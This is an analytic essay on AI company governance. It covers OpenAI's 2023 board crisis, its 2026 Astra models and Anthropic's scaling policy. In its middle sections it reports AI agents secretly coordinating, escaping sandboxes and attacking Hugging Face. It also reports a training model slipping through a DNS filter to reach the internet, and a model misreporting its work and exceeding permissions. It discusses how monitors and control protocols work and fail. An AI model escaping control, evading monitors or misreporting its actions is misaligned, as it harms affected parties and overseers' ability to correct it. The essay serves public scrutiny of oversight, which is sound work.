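The board may have lost because it used a legitimate power badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named people the directors might want to question, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them. Lopatto reported that Toner confirmed the directors hadn't let Altman or Brockman give their side and hadn't consulted Microsoft or other investors. Four people signed the dismissal, but much of their evidence came from Murati, though Toner and McCauley also had their own complaints about what Altman had told the board.

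The directors' choice of Murati was probably their worst mistake. According to Toner, Murati had said she would serve only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, but the directors were relying on her to do that. Toner complained that Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said her concerns about Altman were entirely about management. The directors could have asked her before the vote whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff, and chosen someone else if she wouldn't.

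The directors had a reason for secrecy before 17 November. Sutskever didn't show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and losing one of the four votes would have prevented the dismissal. That reason no longer applied after the vote. They could then have given the staff two or three documented examples, unless they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. Even Shear, whom they had just hired, was asking for evidence.

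Toner and McCauley later put more of the blame on the system. They argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. On this view, directors can hold such a power only until they use it against the interests of investors and staff, and better preparation would only have delayed the board's defeat. Both women have an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that they mishandled the dismissal, but it is still plausible. A more detailed announcement would not have protected the employees' share sale or prevented Microsoft from offering them jobs.

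But boards of other companies that depend on investors and skilled staff do dismiss chief executives and survive. Microsoft was at least publicly willing to work with Murati on the first day, and the staff complained in their letter about how the board had acted. If Murati had defended the decision and the directors had published their evidence, perhaps half the staff would have signed instead of nearly all, and OpenAI might have survived that. The evidence fits a more limited conclusion than Toner and McCauley's: a board can overrule its funders and employees for a while if it can persuade enough of the employees, but its legal right alone won't protect it if both groups unite against it.

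A board may also find it easier to delay a model than to dismiss a chief executive, because investors and staff lose much less from a delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up later, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

A laboratory can strengthen that narrower power before a dispute begins. It could sign a contract that bars its computing supplier from running any model the board has not approved, which would have covered the test in India. It could also keep enough money in reserve to pay its staff through a long delay. But no contract can make the staff stay, so the directors would still need to explain a refusal well enough for the people who built the model to accept it.

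## OpenAI in 2026: the Astra models

After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI set up a formal procedure for deciding whether its models are safe enough to develop and release. In 2026 it had to apply this procedure to the Astra models, the first of which could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September after a delay, stopped training its most capable models later that month, and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It has described the evidence behind these decisions in some detail but has not said who made them.

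### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The procedure dates from December 2023, a month after the board tried and failed to remove Altman. Under the plan described in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), testers would report on each model to a Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders would decide what to do, and the board could veto their decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the procedure, later added a board committee to oversee the leadership's decisions. The advisory group, whose members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject" these recommendations.

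The advisory group therefore has no veto. If it recommends against a release and the leadership disagrees, only the board or its committee can stop the release.

OpenAI created this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. He was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Later that year the company reorganised the committee without him. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. The company's leaders would brief the committee before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

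In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, as counted by the watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require extra safeguards or halt a release.

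It is still unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on new models, but the framework mentions only oversight. A model still under review on its planned release date would have to wait if approval is required, but could be released if the committee can only object. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract wording and to explain which decisions count as safety and security.

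Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. He said that at other times the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a model. The coalition calls the testimony encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. OpenAI also hasn't said how many releases the committee reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether two delays are many or few. The trial ended in May 2026, so both requests came before the decisions about Astra described below.

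The protection a second veto adds depends on where the committee gets its evidence. In the earlier example, two independent judges, each with a veto, together passed 4% of unsafe systems. If OpenAI's leadership and the committee were each as accurate as those judges, but shared a verdict half the time because the committee knew the model mainly from the leadership's briefing, together they would pass 12%.

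### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) were running in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code there, and also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

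Not For Private Gain assembled the earlier warnings from what OpenAI and its researchers later disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board | A team noticed the messages that month but didn't grasp their significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
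| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI realised its models were responsible about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |

The advice of 27 June was in effect a go/no-go decision. The test would continue unless somebody showed that it had to stop, and the burden of proof had been the same the night before Challenger's launch. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the staff may have grown used to misbehaving agents, as NASA had grown used to damaged O-rings.

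By 4 July the agents had brought down a server, and OpenAI needed three days to start testing again. That was a clearer warning than the messages in May, which may stand out more in hindsight because the team that saw them may have had many other strange results to explain. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. The coalition thinks the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, counted it among 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

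Nobody outside OpenAI knows what part the Safety and Security Committee played. The 2025 agreements gave it oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it had the authority to ask about the tests. But it could hardly have asked without being told that agents were escaping, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told it. The company did say that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Сизов reported that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by the second week of September.

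In August OpenAI introduced a rule for cases where monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't, Help Net Security reported. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June would have needed a reason to continue if a monitor had raised the alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

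### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

Astra took no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The company had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the attack. It held back a larger training run for later versions of Astra until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

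OpenAI had good evidence of the danger. Astra got a perfect score on a standard hacking benchmark, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. When human experts set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws there too and combined them into working attacks.

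The case for release was that Astra was harder to misuse and better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. This finding rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection.

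Most of these results show that Astra is better than Sol, but the framework's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A more capable model can improve on its predecessor and still fail that test. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but did three times as much damage each time, the expected damage would be 1.5 times as large. OpenAI partly allowed for this by initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

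The framework was of limited help because it contained no specific safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework, but it hadn't finished when it labelled Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need".

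OpenAI could answer that safeguards written in 2025 for a hypothetical model would have been worse than ones written after a real attack. That seems likely, and the company did slow down while it worked on the new safeguards. But people who write requirements a few weeks before a release already know which ones the model can meet. OpenAI could have asked someone without a stake in the release to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, but it has not said that it did.

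Outside tests published on 28 September were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, and the institute and OpenAI set it different tasks, so their results could both be correct. Even so, Astra would have looked safer to a decision-maker who had seen only OpenAI's results than to one who had seen both.

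OpenAI wrote that "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient, without saying who "we" refers to. Neither of its September posts identifies who approved Astra, and *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee has the final say, it must at least have allowed Astra to proceed, but there seems to be no public statement that it reviewed or cleared the model. It is also unclear what the advisory group recommended and whether Altman made the final decision himself.

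### The pause after 20 September

On 20 September a model in training reached the internet despite the new precautions. OpenAI had asked the model to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the model tried other search engines, but the sandbox blocked them. The model then found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

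OpenAI's safety case for the work had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second apparently held, because monitoring detected the behaviour, according to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Because the safety case stated its assumptions, OpenAI could tell which one had failed and what other work relied on it.

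The company stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. This response was much wider than the one in June, although the agent had done far less harm than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI also stated in advance that, before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could fail to meet the first condition, but it could meet the second just by running the tests. In the tests, teams of OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet again. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that it hadn't found a route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity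 from our monitors", so routes that are harder to exploit may remain. A stricter condition might have been that the agents fail to escape for a week after the last repair.

Press reports that the pause lasted 11 days rely on OpenAI's own count, which The Tribune quotes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, when the agent got out. But OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else, so most training was probably idle for less than 11 days.

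The public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened. At almost the same time, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the repairs. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting, ran the tests and judged the results without needing anyone else's agreement. It has not named the people who ordered or ended the pause.

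### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarised an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. She said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

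GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding jobs without help. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could also teach it to get past a user's restrictions, so Astra's persistence and its overstepping may have had the same cause.

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The accounts of her remarks don't give the model's scores or the level it had to reach, and they don't mention a new capability threshold. OpenAI seems to have stopped the model because of how it behaved, which the thresholds in its framework hardly cover. Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a usable rule in such a case, but the standard then depends on how honest the previous model was.

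The public lost little by the decision, since OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost more, because it had to announce the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. If the company had considered only that week's revenue, it would probably have released the model.

Jackson doubts that cancelling a model as too dangerous makes good publicity for the next one, because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. One of its models had escaped eight days earlier, and a scandal involving a newly released one would have been very expensive. The cancellation is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI does under close public scrutiny than of what it would do under less scrutiny.

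The reports name only one official, Jain, and attribute the decision to "the company". Her team may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed at once. Altman may equally have overruled people who wanted to go ahead, or the committee may have asked for a delay. Knowing who made the decision would show whether the head of safety systems can stop a model that the chief executive wants to release, but only if the two disagreed.

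### Whether OpenAI should have had the choice

Jackson published his article in the newsletter Transformer the day after the announcement. He credits OpenAI for withholding the model and for its pauses, but thinks it is "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether a new, more capable model is safe enough for the public. He argues that laboratories have a strong financial incentive to offer the best model on the market, and that rivals can take advantage when one holds back. He also thinks OpenAI is hard to trust because it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and seemingly took weeks to tell the officials concerned that its agents had got into Australian government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

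A reader replied beneath the article that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This does not answer Jackson's argument, but it does show that his headline is overstated. A government is unlikely to force a laboratory to release a model that the laboratory's own testers distrust. Under any licensing system, OpenAI could still withhold a model but would need approval to release one. Jackson's proposal would not have affected GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld anyway, but it might have affected GPT-6 Astra if a regulator had seen the AI Security Institute's results before the release.

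A regulator would also make mistakes, and a second veto would block more safe systems as well as more unsafe ones. That tradeoff may well be worth it for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but it is harder to justify for a small update to an ordinary model. A licensing system would therefore need some way to distinguish the two cases.

A more serious difficulty is that Jackson's argument is about release, but the worst events of the summer happened before release. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, and the agent that escaped in September was still in training. A government that examined only finished models would have missed both. Amodei's proposed law would also cover training and internal use, so it fits OpenAI's record better than a release licence does.

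Reporter.gr reported that after the cancellation an OpenAI spokesperson said governments have an important role in setting safety standards, and that the rules should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. OpenAI therefore does not claim that it should decide alone. Industry-wide rules would address Jackson's worry about rivals better than his worry about OpenAI. If every laboratory had to meet the same standard, each would lose less by waiting, but somebody would still have to check that OpenAI had met it.

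OpenAI could also object to being described as "any private company". OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company, and directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they make safety decisions. If that arrangement works, the Safety and Security Committee already gives the public some of the protection Jackson wants from a regulator, and the committee can act during training as well as before a release.

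### The same people on both boards

Not For Private Gain doubts that the arrangement works. When it reported in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. Two directors who had recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Under the agreements, directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties. Training can remind them which duty applies, but they would still be reviewing decisions they might have supported as company directors.

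The nonprofit also has money at stake, because it owns OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion that are meant to fund its charitable work. A committee member who thought only of the nonprofit's mission could sincerely believe that a successful release would fund a great deal of good. Because the charity is itself one of the largest shareholders, the rule against considering shareholders' gains is harder to apply than it seems.

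The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help with oversight, although it has hired people to give grants and run its operations. It had no chief executive either. The committee's members work part-time. If five members each gave one day a week, together they would do the work of one full-time reviewer. They would be overseeing a company in which 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before anyone understood what the agents were doing. Without staff of their own, the members depend on OpenAI's employees to tell them what to look at.

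Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and has incomplete information. OpenAI may have lent staff to the committee without announcing it, and Kolter's two delays show that the committee has some influence. But OpenAI could answer most of these criticisms, without helping hackers, by publishing a list of the committee's staff and the dates on which the committee was told about each escape.

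The agreements require a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining that board and the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), so his appointment appears to close one of the gaps.

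Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems can be made to act in people's interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these were subjective estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

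Christiano's views and training make him less likely than most directors to accept a reassuring summary, but he is one member of a committee and can't make its work public by himself. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because outsiders can see which models OpenAI releases but not what the committee said about them.

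### Reviews that "may" take place

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI gave a fuller account of its reviews at the research, internal and public stages. At each stage it asks whether four kinds of protection are enough together: the model's alignment, its sandbox, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it has least reason to trust the model. The model's alignment matters more as it gains access to more systems.

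Some of the changes make it easier to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI no longer connects its most advanced models to the live internet during training. A central system called the Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, 凤凰网 reported, and research jobs on the most advanced models now stop automatically if the Control Room itself fails. In June the agents would have kept running unless somebody intervened.

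The company was vaguer about who gives the instruction. OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain interprets the 2025 framework as making the advisory group responsible for judging whether safeguards were sufficient. The word "may" suggests that OpenAI can now make some of these judgements without the group.

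This could just be loose wording in a blog post. It also makes practical sense, because OpenAI starts far more training runs and tests than a group of senior leaders could examine, so someone lower down has to decide on the routine ones. But then the procedure needs a rule about which cases go to the group. Without one, the people running a test will decide for themselves whether anyone should review it.

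OpenAI has little legal reason to be precise. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. The coalition points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second document, which omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging safeguards and applies mostly to released models. OpenAI could therefore skip an advisory group review of an internal test without breaking the rules that California enforces.

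The responders who saw suspicious activity on 27 June made the kind of judgement that the word "may" allows. If OpenAI had required them to report the activity to the advisory group, senior people would have had about two weeks to stop the test before the agents reached Hugging Face.

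## Anthropic: approval by named officers

OpenAI has not said who approved GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's rules give such decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. In November 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identified Sam McCandlish as the officer. Both men co-founded Anthropic.

### What the two officers sign

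Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers its models pose, the safeguards against them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. Amodei and McCandlish then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for release or development that follow from it.

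The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally find out about these approvals afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

The board and the Trust vote on a decision to go ahead only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it, and both must approve. The policy uses this term for the argument that AI models like Anthropic's are very dangerous, but that releasing another adds little to the danger because rivals' models already exist.

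| Who | Usual Risk Report | Report that relies on marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's experts | Assess the risks and write the draft | The same |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | Approve |
| Board | Learns of the decision afterwards | Must also approve |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns of the decision afterwards; can demand an outside review | Must also approve |
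| Outside reviewers | Comment publicly in some cases, without a vote | The same |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows the kind of claim the two officers have to judge. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If these phrases meant 2% and 60%, the chance of misalignment that the precautions fail to contain would be 0.8%, just under the 1% limit in the earlier example. If "very unlikely" meant 5% instead, the chance would be 2%, over the limit. So a small difference in judgement can determine whether a model is acceptable.

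The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. This review may find gaps in the reasoning, but the question is whether Claude is misaligned, and nobody could rely on its review if it were.

Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Amodei and McCandlish approve the report before the reviewers receive it, so criticism could arrive five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

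### If the officers disagree

Both officers must approve, so either can apparently stop a model. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and removes the Responsible Scaling Officer. Chief executives usually choose their senior staff, so Amodei could presumably replace an officer who kept refusing. That would be much easier with an ordinary employee than with a co-founder.

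The officer's job security affects how much the second signature reduces the risk of approving an unsafe system. With the error rates from the earlier example, two independent officers approve 4% of unsafe systems if both hold firm. If the Responsible Scaling Officer gives way in half of the cases where he objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead, they approve 12%. If he always gives way, they approve 20%, the same as with one signature. Anthropic could prevent much of this increase by letting the Trust appoint and remove the officer and by sending every disagreement to the board.

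The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how the company carries it out, and receives reports of breaches. He would therefore probably decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision, and so whether the board and the Trust get a vote. The same difficulty arises when the people who write a standard also grade against it.

Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work under him. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board gets an update on reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. According to Anthropic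 (2026), a more detailed reporting procedure published in March lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

These channels are useful when somebody has broken a rule. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous, but sees that both officers followed the procedure, has no breach to report. The outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year also checks whether the company followed the procedure, not whether its decisions were right. An objector would at least have colleagues who know about the risks, because Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to 200 or more employees.

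The Trust can't veto an ordinary release, but it can choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive for approving one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that because the company is a public benefit corporation, the law permits its directors to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, since they may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. A commenter on the online post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought Anthropic's board could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. OpenAI's directors also had the law on their side when they dismissed their chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

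### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a stricter rule. It said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise was never quite absolute, and a later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, provided for temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once.

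Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. It introduced Risk Reports, provisions for outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. It also separated Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every laboratory should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter unilaterally.

The current version requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that have passed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must wait until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or loses its significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic must do at least as well before it goes ahead. Neither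 rule covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the case Anthropic seems most worried about. In that case, the board and the Trust would vote if the company relied on marginal risk, but the policy has no criteria for when they should refuse.

Anthropic says it made the change because one company's pause doesn't make the world safe. If careful developers stop and others continue, according to the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

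The earlier example of five laboratories can test this argument. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, the chance that at least one releases the dangerous system falls from 41% to 34%, so a pause by one company still helps. The pause would do harm overall only if it raised the risk from each of the other four from 10% to more than 12.3%. That might happen if rivals depend on Anthropic's safety research or copy its precautions, but nobody has measured the effect.

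Anthropic could reply that it is more careful than its rivals. If its own risk were 5%, a rise in each rival's risk to about 11.1% would cancel the benefit of its pause. But the old promise applied only when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, and a laboratory in that position can't assume it is more careful than the others.

### A rule that its author can rewrite

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing that it would not keep its promise instead of quietly breaking it. He still thinks the company broke its word to people who had relied on it, and that this will make agreements between laboratories and with governments harder. In a follow-up, thezvi argues that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so readers have to trust the company. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

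Anthropic had always described the policy as something it would revise. Amodei and McCandlish can't rewrite it alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust. But the board doesn't need the Trust's agreement, and it is the board of the company the policy is supposed to restrain. Anthropic can therefore still drop a rule when following it becomes expensive.

The company's record gives some support to both sides. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published four lapses, including a set of tests completed three days late. It could easily have kept quiet about something so minor. It then relaxed two of the rules it hadn't met, allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three and dropping a fixed safety margin that its methods couldn't measure reliably. Anthropic's explanation that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing is believable,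 but an outsider can't easily tell whether a rule was badly designed or merely inconvenient.

The new Roadmap raises a similar problem. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at least as effective as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That may well be true, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

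A promise that a company can withdraw still has some force if withdrawing it would hurt the company. The change in February brought Anthropic unfriendly headlines, and the company depends on its reputation to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. The risk to its reputation can keep a company to a mildly inconvenient rule. That risk is unlikely to be enough when keeping the rule would mean losing the race to build the next model, which is when the promise to pause was supposed to apply.

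### Passing the research threshold

The threshold for automating AI research has now tested the policy. Anthropic considers the threshold passed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it released the previous model. This was sensible because the precaution didn't depend on an uncertain judgment.

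Anthropic then clarified the threshold twice, each time ruling out an easier way to meet it. In April it said that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough unless capabilities also improved twice as fast. In July it added that help from AI wouldn't count if it only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, the document that reports a model's test results. The card stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research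 is heading. METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so passing a threshold like this one could have stopped its work. The consequences are now milder and partly unclear. Outside review is required only for reports on a model that Anthropic concludes has passed the threshold. If the company as a whole has passed it but no single model has, review may never be required, though the Trust could demand one or Anthropic could volunteer for one. Otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy requires.

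The announcement also came on the day that Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. News that AI is doubling a company's rate of progress is a warning to the public, but it may also attract investors, though that doesn't make it false. Anthropic probably had better reasons to be accurate in a prospectus, where misstatements carry legal risk, than in a document that only its own officers enforce.

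### A delay that no rule required

Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run until January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had postponed the launch of some models, and had kept an advanced model from full internal use while it did more tests and improved its monitoring.

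The policy didn't require Anthropic to wait, since it was hardly alone in the lead. But since April the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks it should. The delay is therefore good evidence against the view that nothing would make Anthropic stop once it had dropped its promise. It was also long enough to matter. Mathur writes that leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it in six weeks.

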